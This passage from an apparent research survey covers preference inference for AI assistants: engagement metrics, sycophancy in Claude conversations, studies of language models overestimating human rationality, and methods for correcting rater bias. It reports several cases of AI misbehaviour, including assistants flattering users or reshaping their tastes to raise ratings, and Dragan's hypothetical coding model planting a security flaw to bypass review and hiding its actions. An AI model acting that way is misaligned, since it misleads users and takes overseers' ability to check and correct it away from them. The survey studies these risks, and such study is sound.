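| Chance that she stays interested (q) | Moreishness (p) | Items watched | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

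A platform that counts items can't tell the last two rows apart, although the visit is worth 10 to her in one and nothing in the other. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the platform can change only moreishness, the setting that maximises engagement leaves her with zero welfare. Engagement rises steadily up to that setting, then falls to zero because she stops visiting. If moreish content is also more valuable to her, a moderate amount can benefit her, but maximising engagement still leaves her with zero welfare.

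In the model, the forward-looking side's preferences are her real ones. That is a normative assumption. If she has no single set of true preferences, it is less clear what engagement fails to measure.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) found evidence of a similar gap on Twitter. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, they compared the platform's engagement-based ranking with a feed that showed the newest tweets first. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to select convenient results afterwards. The ranking amplified emotionally charged tweets that were hostile to political opponents, and users said these made them feel worse about the other side. Users also didn't prefer the political tweets that the ranking selected.

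Milli and colleagues then explored ranking tweets by what users said they wanted. This reduced angry and partisan content but may also have favoured tweets that people already agreed with. Stated preferences are another proxy, and a platform that optimised them hard could create other problems.

### When people approve of being misled

Chatbot developers often train models on people's ratings of answers instead of on measures of attention. People tend to rate an answer soon after reading it, before they can know how well its advice will work out. Training on such ratings can encourage sycophancy, in which a model puts agreement or flattery ahead of accuracy. In the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (Dragan, 2024), Anca Dragan, who co-wrote several of the studies described earlier, mentions an experiment on tasks where the researchers knew the true reward. Training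 on human feedback improved the model's ratings while its real performance got worse, apparently because its answers had become harder for people to evaluate.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for related harms in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. They use "disempowerment potential" to describe conversations that could lead people to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. A Claude model rated each relevant conversation on a four-level scale from none to severe. In a validation test, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, though that is a lenient standard on such a short scale.

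Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). But moderate or severe risk of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. When there was a risk of false beliefs, the assistant usually validated what the user already thought, sometimes with words like "CONFIRMED", and rarely made anything up. Users typically asked for validation, got it and built further claims on it.

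The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share of thumbs up was higher than average in conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, and in those where people had visibly adopted false beliefs. It was well below average only when there were signs that people had acted against their values or adopted judgements that weren't their own, and these signs often included regret. This fits the problem with biased feedback, since people who don't know they have been misled can't mark the assistant down for it.

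These results don't prove that people prefer such answers. The users chose whether to leave a rating, each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply. Sharma and colleagues therefore also tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Developers use this kind of reward model in training. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each and used the preference model to select among them. The share of disempowering replies it selected barely changed when it had more replies to select from. The preference model favoured these replies less than the users' ratings would suggest, but it didn't reliably select against them either.

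### Changing the person to fit the goal

An assistant can also raise its score by changing what the person wants. Suppose a reader rates balanced news at 6 out of 10 each day. An assistant could show her outraged commentary, which she rates at 4 for the first week and, once she has acquired the taste, at 9 after that. Over one week, the assistant gets 42 points for balanced news and 28 for outraged commentary. Over 30 days, it gets 180 and 235. An assistant that plans a month ahead would therefore change her tastes, even though nobody told it to, and her later ratings would seem to confirm that it had understood her.

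Dragan points out that people's wants change over time and that AI models might influence those changes. Her talk includes an example from Micah Carroll, a co-author of the Twitter study, and his collaborators. A person with an addiction would ideally like to be free of it, but may give better feedback in the moment to an assistant that feeds the addiction than to one that urges restraint. An assistant that learned from this feedback would help keep the person addicted, and they would keep giving the same feedback.

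Armstrong and Mindermann, who divide a person into a reward function and a planner, offer a definition for such cases. An assistant overrides someone's reward function when it puts her in a situation where her way of choosing leads to high regret, as measured by that reward function. By this definition, an assistant that sent Evans and colleagues' naive planner past the donut store on her way to the vegetarian cafe would override her goals, even though it never changed her tastes and she went into the store of her own accord.

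They also explain why an assistant might be expected to do this. Suppose the maximum score is 100 and Alice can achieve 50 on her real goals. The assistant could alter her so that she pursues some very easy goal instead, on which she would score 100, while her score on her real goals slips to 49.8. It thinks there is only a 1% chance that the new goal would count as what she truly wants. The expected score is still

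0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 49.8 = 50.3

which is better than leaving her alone. The assistant gets to choose the new goal, so it can search for one that makes this sum work. A small chance that altered wants count as real wants can therefore be enough to make altering people worthwhile.

The incentive is stronger if Alice makes mistakes. An assistant could then raise her score on her real goals by taking over her decisions, or by turning her into a perfect planner. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a robot that served people's preferences best would take control away from them. They call this the darker side of an argument that robots shouldn't blindly obey irrational people.

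The definition doesn't solve this problem. It has no natural default, so an assistant that fails to make Alice perfectly rational also counts as overriding her. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that it doesn't yet capture ideas like mental integrity or self-determination. It also measures regret by the inferred reward function, so an assistant that wrongly believed Alice wanted donuts would count it as an override to keep her away from the store, but not to send her past it.

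### Knowing what people want but pursuing something else

Dragan explains why assistants may keep pursuing wrongly inferred goals even as they get better at understanding people. Around 2015, the worry was that a robot told to clean a room would knock down a carefully built house of cards because it couldn't predict that the person would want to keep it. A language model like Gemini can now predict that the person probably would. But developers don't know how to extract that knowledge and make it the target of training. They still train models on a reward inferred from human feedback, which is biased and incomplete.

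Dragan gives the example of a model that writes software. Reviewers approve its changes when the code looks good and passes its tests, but they miss some subtle faults. The model may end up with the goal of getting as many changes as possible into use. If it later gets permission to run experiments without a person checking each change, its best strategy could be to plant a security flaw that lets it bypass review permanently. The model could do this even if it knew that nobody wanted it, because its goal is to get changes accepted.

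A possible solution is to ask the model what people want and train it on the reply. Dragan finds this promising but reports that the replies were still unreliable in 2024. One question was whether the model would settle for making people think they were happy if real happiness were very hard to provide. The model answered no when it had to explain its answer and yes when it didn't.

Understanding people can make an assistant with a wrong goal more dangerous. If it believed people wanted endless software changes, it would have no reason to hide them, so people would have plenty of chances to correct it. If it knew they would object, however, it could pursue the goal on a large scale only by hiding its actions or preventing people from stopping it. Dragan thinks it would help to keep assistants uncertain about the reward function, so that they don't assume a lot of something is good because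 a little of it was. But if the feedback is systematically biased, an assistant would still infer the wrong goal.

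## Do current AI assistants misjudge how people decide?

The simulated assistants in the earlier sections used decision models that researchers wrote as formulas. Claude, ChatGPT and other language-model assistants contain no such formula, but they learned expectations about people during training. Researchers can measure these expectations by describing someone's options and asking the assistant what she chose, or by describing her choice and asking what she likes. They then compare the answers with data from real people.

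### Predicting gambles and reading preferences

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, used both methods. For the first, they took 9,831 problems in which people had chosen between two gambles, such as a sure $4 and a 50% chance of $10. At least 15 people had answered each problem. They had five language models predict what a participant would choose, then compared the predictions with people's real choices and with the simple rule of taking the gamble with the higher average payout. In the example, the rule picks the 50% chance, which is worth $5 on average.

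| | Correlation with the rule | Correlation with people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| People | 0.48 | – |

GPT-4o predicted that people would follow the rule almost every time, but they followed it less often. Its predictions were much closer to the rule than Llama-3-70B's, but no better at matching what people chose. When asked what monkeys would choose, GPT-4o gave answers that were less rational and closer to what humans had actually chosen.

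The gap between 0.94 and 0.48 somewhat overstates the problem. Each model gave a single answer per problem, while the human figure is based on the share of people choosing each gamble. If people followed the rule with occasional slips, their choices would also correlate imperfectly with it. But the results were similar when the models predicted the share of people choosing each gamble. The finding depends on letting the models reason step by step. When they answered immediately, their predictions were noisy, and GPT-4-Turbo seemed to ignore the probabilities in some problems.

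For the second method, the models ranked 47 choices between groups of sweets by how strongly each choice showed a liking for one particular sweet. Someone who takes that sweet over two others probably likes it more than someone who had no alternative. Another version used electric shocks instead of sweets, and choosing one shock over two reveals very little. The benchmark for rational inference combined Bayes' rule with the Boltzmann formula. With sweets, GPT-4o's rankings correlated at 0.95 with this benchmark and at 0.97 with people's rankings from an earlier experiment. With shocks, its correlation with people's rankings was 0.87.

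So the models interpret other people's choices much as people do, even though they mispredict what people choose. This makes the error hard to notice. If an assistant explains a user's choice by assuming she chose sensibly, a human reviewer will probably find the explanation convincing, because the reviewer would have assumed the same. The sweets task, like Evans and colleagues' lunch-walk experiments, measures agreement between judges, so it can't show whether they are right. It also gives the judges little reason to consider temptation or ignorance.

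### Have newer models improved?

Much more capable models have since replaced these five. The later studies used different tests, so none is an exact replication, but several found the same tendency. In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) had models including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash play a game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and the closest to a fixed fraction of the average, such as two-thirds, wins. If everyone reasons perfectly, they all pick 0. Real people rarely do, so a good player has to guess how far the others will reason. The models treated their opponents as more sophisticated than human players treat theirs. Alekseenko and colleagues point out that this isn't true of every game, since other researchers found models less sophisticated than people in a game about requesting money.

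Outside games, *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) found that models simulating participants in business experiments made decisions closer to the best possible ones than real participants did, although the models reproduced some typical human errors. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) reports that extended reasoning didn't improve GPT-5's simulations of how people handle online security, and suggests that larger models may give idealised answers. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that reasoning models also tend to maximise expected gains when they choose for themselves, but a model's own choices may not match its predictions of people's choices.

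The most recent models still predict individuals poorly. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT 5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Given all but one of a person's answers to a 50-question personality survey, no model predicted the missing answer more than 49% of the time. In the number-guessing game, no model won more than 17% of its sessions against recorded human players. The older GPT-4.1 won 17%, while GPT 5.6 Sol won 10%. We can't tell from these win rates whether the models overestimated or underestimated how much people reason.

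Huang and colleagues also found that predictions from the leading general-purpose models varied too little, with standard deviations only 53% to 70% as large as those of people's real answers. Claude Opus 5's predictions came closest to the human average but varied the least. An assistant with this fault will tend to predict that an unusual user will behave like a typical one, whether or not it also overestimates how rational people are.

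### Does training an assistant make this worse?

Developers train a base model to predict text, then train it further to be a useful assistant. This further training may be part of why assistants misjudge how people decide. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, collected about 26 million responses from 208,021 participants in psychology experiments. In almost every comparison, the base versions of Qwen, Llama and Olmo models predicted these responses better than the versions with further training.

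The differences were small, averaging 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for those trained to reason. But in the Qwen family, the difference for instruction-following models grew from 0.02 to 0.16 over four generations, even as the base models improved. Binz and colleagues suggest that training a model to give correct answers may overwrite what it had learned about people's errors. They also found that telling a model someone's age, nationality, education and other details hardly helped it predict that person's responses.

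Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, found a more mixed pattern. They compared 120 base models with assistants from the same developers. In games with several rounds, such as bargaining, the base model predicted people better in 213 of 235 comparisons. But the assistants predicted better in 57 of 71 comparisons on one-round games and 62 of 90 on choices between gambles. Even in the bargaining game, the assistants did better in the first round and worse afterwards. Shapira and colleagues suggest that assistants learn to expect behaviour people approve of. This works well when people behave as theory recommends, but not once they start to retaliate or bluff.

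The result for gambles is compatible with the finding that assistants expect too much rationality in this kind of choice, because an assistant can predict people better than its base model does and still overestimate their rationality. Also, reasoning brought out the excessive rationality in Liu and colleagues' tests, whereas Shapira and colleagues read the models' predictions directly from their internal probabilities, without letting them reason first. Neither comparison of base models with assistants covers the leading commercial systems, whose base versions aren't public.

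### Telling an assistant what you want, or showing it

An assistant can also learn about a particular user from her instructions or her past choices. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared the two. In the study, 267 people chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. One version of the agent, built on Claude Opus 4.5, received the 13 choices and another received the instructions. Both then predicted what the person would choose in 13 new pairs. People had a reason to take care because an agent's choices could determine their bonus.

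| What the agent knew about the person | New choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Two choices from easy pairs | 68% |
| Her written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions Claude wrote after seeing her 13 choices | 73% |
| Her 13 choices | 74% |

Two choices were enough to match the written instructions if they came from difficult pairs or from pairs designed to expose departures from standard theory. Two choices from easy pairs weren't enough, presumably because nearly everyone picks the same option in those. A standard economic model fitted to the same 13 choices scored 75%, so Claude used the information about as well as the model did. The results were similar with GPT-5.4.

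The instructions that Claude wrote did almost as well as the choices themselves, which suggests that words can convey these preferences but people struggle to find the right ones. People's instructions averaged 239 characters, compared with 1,546 for Claude's. People used words like "highest" and "chance" more often than Claude did, and Claude used "expected" and "value" more often.

Past choices worked better for 46% of people, instructions for 28%, and the two tied for the remaining 27%. With only 13 new pairs, each prediction is worth almost 8 percentage points, so a single choice could move someone from one group to another. The average advantage of 3 points is less than half a choice per person. Participants were also not significantly better than chance at picking the method that suited them. Where the two agents differed, 56% of people delegated to the better one.

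### Does predicting someone's choices serve her?

Using past choices instead of instructions helped most for people who often violated the standard theory of rational choice. In one kind of violation, someone prefers a sure $30 to an 80% chance of $40, but prefers a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. The second pair divides both probabilities in the first by four, which shouldn't change the person's preference under the theory. For people with no violations, the two methods worked about equally well. Each additional violation lowered accuracy by 4.1 points for the agent using instructions and by 2.6 points for the agent using past choices.

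The experiment counts a prediction as correct if it matches what the person later chose. An agent therefore scores well by repeating her pattern of choices, whether the pattern is a mistake or reflects an attitude to risk that she would stand by after thinking about it, so the 74% figure doesn't show whether an agent serves people or copies their biases. Many of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants revised their choices to fit rules they had endorsed, which suggests that at least some people would reject such patterns in themselves.

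An assistant that predicts people badly might serve them better. If it wrongly expects someone to take the gamble with the higher average payout, and chooses that way for her over hundreds of small bets, she'll probably end up richer than if it had predicted her correctly. But if it made the same assumption about a single bet of her rent money, it would override her sensible wish for safety.

Ellis and Huang note that present bias could make what people say differ from what they choose, so it is unclear which reflects their true preference. An agent that followed Alice's record of days off would postpone her paper, while one that followed an instruction to finish it early would start it now. The lottery experiment gives no reason to trust the days off. How an agent handles such a conflict may depend on the model it is built on. When the lottery choices and the written instructions led to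 different predictions, an agent given both followed the instructions 67% of the time if built on Claude and 49% if built on GPT-5.4.

### When people are wrong about their own preferences

Another weakness of written instructions is that people may not know what drives their choices. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) showed 50 people pairs of imagined emails and asked which one they would rather have AI help them draft. The 16 emails differed in urgency, the effort needed to write them, the importance of the other person and whether the message was routine. Each participant made 15 comparisons and then ranked the four factors by importance.

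Effort predicted people's choices best, with a correlation of about 0.6, while the correlation for urgency was about zero. Yet people ranked urgency slightly ahead of effort. They mentioned urgency about 20% of the time when explaining individual choices, but 66% of people mentioned it when looking back at the end. A rule that weighted the factors by people's rankings predicted 57.7% of choices, compared with 58.9% for equal weights and 61.3% for weights based on behaviour.

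Lai and colleagues overstate this result when they call it a complete inversion of preferences. The average ranks were 2.06 for urgency and 2.18 for effort, almost a tie, and the most accurate rule beat the least accurate by less than four percentage points. The participants may also have been right about urgency. They tended to want help with urgent routine emails but not with urgent unfamiliar ones, so urgency could matter in both cases but cancel out in the average, although the study was too small to confirm this. Still, asking people on a settings page when they want help may be less useful than recording when they accept it.

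### Requests that aren't yet intentions

Both experiments assume that people have preferences for an assistant to discover. Jo, De Simone and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Alignment has a Fantasia Problem* that people often approach an assistant before they have worked out what they want. Someone who asks for an essay, for example, may not yet have decided what to argue. If the assistant writes a polished draft, it makes that decision for her, and she may never notice.

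Jo and colleagues describe three ways this can go wrong, which often overlap. The assistant may act before the person has formed a goal. The result may satisfy her at first but work against her longer-term interests, as when a student gets a finished problem set and learns nothing. Or the first draft may become an anchor that limits what she considers afterwards. Jo and colleagues attribute these failures partly to people, who prefer quick results and find it hard to put what they know into words, and partly to training that rewards complete answers.

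A goal that the person hasn't formed yet is a different problem from a wrong decision model. Bayes' rule can recover a reward function from someone's choices only if those choices reflect one, and a better account of human bias won't help an assistant find a goal that doesn't exist yet. Clarifying questions may not help either if they only ask for missing details. Jo and colleagues tried two systems trained to collaborate or ask questions. One often produced finished work too early, and the other tended to ask generic questions that delayed useful help. The researchers propose that an assistant should instead work out which stage of a task the person has reached and let that person make the early decisions.

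The paper acknowledges that many people want quick answers and may resent an assistant that makes them think. Someone who asks for a routine letter usually just wants the letter. The argument also rests on earlier research and illustrative examples, so it doesn't establish how often assistants cause this kind of harm. Measuring that would require asking people some time after the conversation whether they were still satisfied, and such data rarely exist.

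All these errors matter more now that consumer agents can spend money and send messages for their users, because a user can discard a bad draft but can't unsend an email. In Ellis and Huang's example, a traveller asks an agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The agent might buy a non-refundable ticket with an extremely long layover, which she would have rejected immediately but hadn't thought to rule out.

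## Can an assistant learn a person's biases and correct for them?

In Chan and colleagues' simulations, an assistant often inferred a person's goals much better when it knew roughly which bias she had than when it treated her mistakes as noise. But Armstrong and Mindermann proved that this knowledge can't come from her behaviour alone. Every method of correcting for bias therefore adds a normative assumption, whether or not its designers state it. For example, they may assume that people choose nearly optimally, or that psychologists have correctly listed the ways people go wrong.

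### Learning biases from behaviour

Nobody has a complete list of human biases, so it would help if a neural network could learn them from data. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested whether one can. Like Armstrong and Mindermann, they model a person as a reward function and a planner, and try to learn both.

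They start by assuming that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This doesn't rule out the reversed account of her, in which every reward has the opposite sign, so they tried two further assumptions:

- **Some goals are known.** The researchers tell the assistant what the person wanted in some of the tasks. It learns her planner by comparing those goals with her behaviour, then uses the planner to infer her goals in the other tasks.
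- **The person is close to optimal.** The assistant knows none of her goals. It starts with a planner trained on simulated perfect decisions, then adjusts the planner and the inferred goals together until they fit her behaviour.

The planner is a value iteration network. Ordinary value iteration solves the Bellman equation by repeatedly updating the value of each situation from the values of those the person could reach next. The network's layers imitate ten rounds of these updates, but training can change their weights and so distort the calculation, much as a bias would. The same training procedure can adjust either the planner or the goals, with the other held fixed, until the predicted behaviour matches the person's.

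Shah and colleagues simulated 12 kinds of people moving around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares had rewards or penalties. One kind planned perfectly. Five had a bias: naive or sophisticated present bias, short-sightedness, or too much or too little confidence that their moves would succeed. The other six were noisy versions of these. The researchers gave the assistant 8,000 examples of behaviour and, in the version with known goals, the rewards for 7,000 of them. They then computed the best plan for the rewards the assistant inferred and measured how much of the best possible true reward that plan earned.

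| How the assistant modelled the person | Average, all 12 kinds | Perfect planner | Naive present bias | Naive present bias with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network that expects perfect planning | 67.0% | 87.3% | 86.4% | 52.8% |
| Network that expects Boltzmann choices | 79.7% | 73.9% | 74.4% | 77.3% |
| Learned planner, some goals known | 89.5% | 86.9% | 91.1% | 98.5% |
| Learned planner, person assumed close to optimal | 86.4% | 88.5% | 87.5% | 75.8% |
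| Exact calculation that expects perfect planning | 71.9% | 98.1% | 96.1% | 47.7% |

On average, learning the planner worked better than giving the same network a fixed assumption. But the network only approximates planning, which lowered its performance by about 10 percentage points even with people who planned perfectly. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning biases.

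The table supports that conclusion only for people who choose without noise. The exact calculation scored at least 96% on four of the five noise-free biases, even though it wrongly assumed perfect planning. With noisy people it sometimes scored below 10%, which is why its average is lower than either learned planner's. A fairer comparison would have used an exact calculation that assumed Boltzmann choices. Shah thought such a calculation would beat the network version, but the published results don't include one.

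The test also left little room for a better model of the person to help. In a 2020 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Shah explained that performance depended mostly on finding the single best square, so a biased person who eventually reached it revealed it even to an assistant that assumed she planned perfectly. Shah had also expected known goals to help much more than they did. They helped a lot with the two noisy kinds of present bias but slightly hurt performance in some other cases, perhaps because most of the simulated people were close to optimal, as the rival method assumed.

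Without either further assumption, the inferred rewards were almost useless: acting on them earned 2.6% of the maximum on average. Yet this version best predicted what people would do when the walls of the grid moved. It predicted 72% of a perfect planner's moves, compared with 64% for the version that started from near-optimal planning. An engineer who chose between the two by predictive accuracy would therefore pick the one whose inferred rewards were almost useless.

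Both of the successful versions depend on a normative assumption that may be hard to justify outside a simulation. Assuming that people are close to optimal works badly for someone with a serious addiction. Using known goals works only if someone finds out what people want in the training tasks, and if people make the same mistakes in other tasks. Filan suggested paying people in lottery tickets, since two tickets should be worth exactly twice as much as one. But this is true only for people who value a chance in proportion to its probability, and many of Ellis and Huang's participants didn't.

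By the time of the interview, Shah doubted that learning systematic biases in this way would matter much for advanced AI. Shah expected an assistant to find out what people want mainly by reading, asking questions and checking its plans with them, and to get much less than a fifth of the information from watching them do a task.

### Assuming that people forget

An assistant has less to learn if it already knows what kind of limitation to look for. In *More Than Irrational*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025) assume that people's memories fade, but that people choose sensibly given what they remember. For example, someone looking for her phone may search several unlikely places because she has forgotten where she last had it.

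In their test, a simulated person starts in a corridor. She has to look at an object in a room at the bottom, then walk to whichever of two exits at the top has the matching object. At every step, each of her memories of the object disappears with a fixed probability, her forgetting rate. At a rate of 0.4, the memory from one look lasts three steps with probability 0.6³, or about 22%. If she stays for two more looks, the chance that at least one memory lasts for three steps after she leaves rises to about 37%.

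The simulated people learned to plan around their own forgetfulness. Those with perfect memory looked once and went straight to the correct exit. At a forgetting rate of 0.4, they looked several times, and at 0.7 they sometimes walked back to check. Those who forgot everything immediately guessed without looking.

These differences allow an assistant to infer someone's forgetting rate from her movements. For each of a range of possible rates, it simulates many versions of what she might remember and calculates how likely her next move would be under each. It then assigns higher probability to the rates that predict her moves well. The average error in the estimated rate fell by 90% within 45 steps and by 95% within 78.

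Zhu and colleagues then trained an assistant that earned a reward when the person reached the right exit. It could remind her of what she had seen for a small penalty or tell her where to go for a larger one. It rarely interrupted people with forgetting rates of up to 0.3. Between 0.4 and 0.8, it gave many more reminders and some direct advice. From 0.9 upwards, it relied more on direct advice, because someone who immediately forgets a reminder can't use it. Knowing why a person errs therefore helped the assistant choose how to help, as well as which goal to help with. Reminders also have the advantage of leaving the decision to the person.

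The simulated people forgot exactly as the assistant's model predicted, which real people won't, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their account of memory is probably too simple. The assistant was also given the person's goal from the start, so it treated every return to the room as a sign of forgetting. If someone went back because she liked looking at the ball, it would infer that she had a poor memory. The normative assumption is that the person's goal is already settled and forgetting only gets in its way. That is reasonable for a lost phone, since hardly anyone values forgetting where it is, but it means the method doesn't discover what people want.

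### Learning from someone who is still learning

Some mistakes disappear with experience, like those of the film viewer who tries many genres before settling on thrillers. Abdel Sadek and colleagues correct for her early choices without a detailed model of how she learns. But if they assume only that her average loss shrinks to zero, they can identify her favourite genre but nothing else.

To prove this limit, suppose she picks a thriller every time. She makes no mistakes whether she likes only thrillers or likes every genre equally. The recommender gets the same data in both cases, so its estimates must be badly wrong in at least one of them, however long it observes her.

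If she follows the Boltzmann formula, she continues to pick other genres occasionally even after she has learned her own tastes, and how often she does so shows how much she likes them. The recommender can then use

estimated value of a genre = (1 / beta) × (log of its share of her choices − average log share over all genres)

plus a constant that doesn't affect the comparison. If beta is 1 and she picks thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and documentaries 10%, this puts thrillers 0.69 above comedies and comedies 1.10 above documentaries. Two things make the estimates wrong: the recommender has seen only a limited number of choices, and some of those choices date from before she knew her tastes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a limit on the combined error. If her own total error grows with the square root of the number of films, the recommender's grows only slightly faster, so its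 average error per film still shrinks towards zero. The limit is weakest when she hardly ever picks some genre, because a few choices more or less then change the estimate a lot.

This result requires the recommender to know beta. It also requires the viewer to keep making random errors forever, because her choices would reveal only her favourite if she stopped. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture that some method can also keep its predicted choice probabilities close to her true ones, as measured by KL divergence, but they haven't proved it.

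The normative assumption is that experience brings people closer to what they want. That seems reasonable for films, but a smoker may also begin by experimenting and end up with a fixed habit. The method would treat her early refusals as mistakes and her daily smoking as evidence of what she wants.

### Modelling what evaluators believe

People who give feedback can be wrong about what they are judging. In an early experiment with human feedback, a simulated robot was supposed to grasp a ball. Some evaluators watching the video thought it had succeeded when its hand was only in front of the ball, so they rewarded the wrong behaviour. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose interpreting such feedback according to what the evaluator believed had happened. An assistant that accounts for an evaluator's belief that the hand was holding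 the ball can learn that she wants the ball held.

They describe behaviour as a list of features, such as whether a program works or contains a security hole. Then

rating = sum over features of (how strongly she believes the feature is present × how much she values it)

while the true value of the behaviour is the same sum with the features that are really present.

An example with invented numbers shows the difference this makes. Suppose a reviewer values working code at 1, and a security hole lowers a program's value by 5. She rates a safe program 1. She spots the hole in a second program and rates it −4, but misses the hole in a third and rates that 1. An assistant that assumes she notices every hole has to reconcile ratings of −4 and 1 for two programs with the same features. A least-squares fit gives a penalty of 2.5 for a hole, whereas the assistant would get the correct penalty of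 5 if it had information about which hole she missed.

If she had missed both holes, all three ratings would be 1. The assistant that assumes she sees everything would conclude that holes don't matter to her, while the one that models her beliefs would infer nothing either way. Lang and Forré note that in such cases the feedback is compatible even with a reward function that favours security holes.

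A person's feedback provably determines the reward function if every combination of features that can occur is a weighted sum of combinations she believed she was seeing. Roughly, she has to notice each kind of flaw some of the time, but not every time. This is much easier to meet than a standard of perfect supervision, and it matters most when AI systems do work that people struggle to check.

This correction requires knowing what the evaluator believed. Lang and Forré prove that an approximate model of her beliefs is enough if it can represent everything the true model can and still leaves no ambiguity about her goals. They suggest building one from two versions of a capable AI model. One version would examine what the AI system really did. The other would imitate the evaluator's understanding, perhaps because it was prompted to think like a typical evaluator, or because it came from an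 earlier stage of training and had similar blind spots. Developers would find weights that predict her ratings from the imitating version's internal features, then apply those weights to the internal features of the more capable version.

Nobody had tested this when they proposed it, and they call the imitation step the most speculative part. A prompt may change what a model writes without changing how it represents a security hole internally. If so, the assistant would credit her with noticing holes she missed.

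This method assumes that evaluators may be wrong about the facts but not about what they value. This is a mild normative assumption, since most people would want their approval to count for what they thought they were approving. However, the method doesn't help when an evaluator sees everything and still judges badly.

### Using a language model to detect bias

Horter and colleagues address bad judgement directly. For each comparison in the training data, a language model estimates the probability, D, that the rater's preferred answer reflects a cognitive bias. The training procedure then replaces the usual fixed beta with

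beta = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (threshold − D)))

where k controls how sharply beta falls as D passes the threshold. In their main experiment k was 30 and the threshold 0.4, so a D of 0.2 gives a beta of 0.998, while a D of 0.6 gives 0.002. In practice, this works almost like a switch that keeps a comparison or discards it.

The judge scores the answer the rater chose as well as the question. A right answer to a question that most people get wrong is unusually good evidence, and discarding all answers to tricky questions would waste it. In a small test, scoring the chosen answers led to 55% correct answers, while scoring only how likely each question was to cause bias led to 9%.

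The main experiment used about 29,000 questions designed to bring out 29 biases, each with one correct answer and one biased answer. Horter and colleagues simulated raters who preferred the biased answer in three of every four comparisons, fitted reward models to their preferences, and used the reward models to train a small language model, Mistral-7B. Mistral-7B answered 42.4% of the test questions correctly before this training, about 1.8% after training with a fixed beta, and 67.6% after training with the adjusted beta.

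The collapse with a fixed beta shows how optimisation can exaggerate a bias. The raters chose correctly a quarter of the time, but a reward model fitted to their choices scores the biased answer higher, and a language model trained to maximise that score picks it almost every time. Other fixed values of beta did no better, because changing beta never reverses an inferred preference.

The adjusted beta can't reverse a biased comparison either. It can at most remove its influence, so the training has to rely on the quarter of comparisons that were right. Those must count more than three times as much, on average, as the biased ones for the correct answer to come out ahead. The trained model reached 82.7% with equal numbers of correct and biased comparisons, and 53.5% with five biased comparisons for every correct one. If every rater made the same mistake, there would be no correct comparisons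 to learn from.

The method also depends heavily on the judge, another small language model, which identified the more biased of two answers 82% of the time overall. Compared with a fixed beta, the adjusted beta raised the share of correct answers by over 80 percentage points for the 21 types of bias on which the judge was more than 85% accurate, but by at most one point for the four on which it was less than 55% accurate.

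The judge succeeded partly because Horter and colleagues used 20 labelled examples per bias to find the types it systematically got wrong, and reversed its verdicts on those. Without this step, the system would have ignored the correct comparisons for those biases and used the biased ones. They also chose k and the threshold using questions with known answers. The system therefore needed some information about which answers were right before it could correct the raters.

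Logic can show that some judgments are mistaken. In a well-known example, Linda is a former philosophy student who cares deeply about social justice. Most people think she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Logic can rarely settle what someone should prefer. If someone prefers a cautious savings plan to one with a higher average return, a judge might call this loss aversion and discard the preference, even though the person would stand by it after any amount of thought. Language models may be especially prone to this error because they tend to expect people to choose according to average payouts.

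Horter and colleagues recognise that letting a language model decide which preferences to discount risks paternalism. They reply that they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological experiments have shown people to be less rational. This is a good defence in Linda's case but a weaker one for attitudes to risk, since people disagreed about which answers to the Allais paradox were rational. The normative assumption is that psychologists' standards of rationality are right and that the judge applies them correctly. Whether an assistant may overrule people on that basis is a separate question.

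### Training people to fit the model

A developer can ask the person to behave more like the model instead of improving the model of the person. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. Participants compared pairs of short clips of a vehicle moving around a grid. Each move subtracted 1 point, a coin added 1 and reaching the goal added 50.

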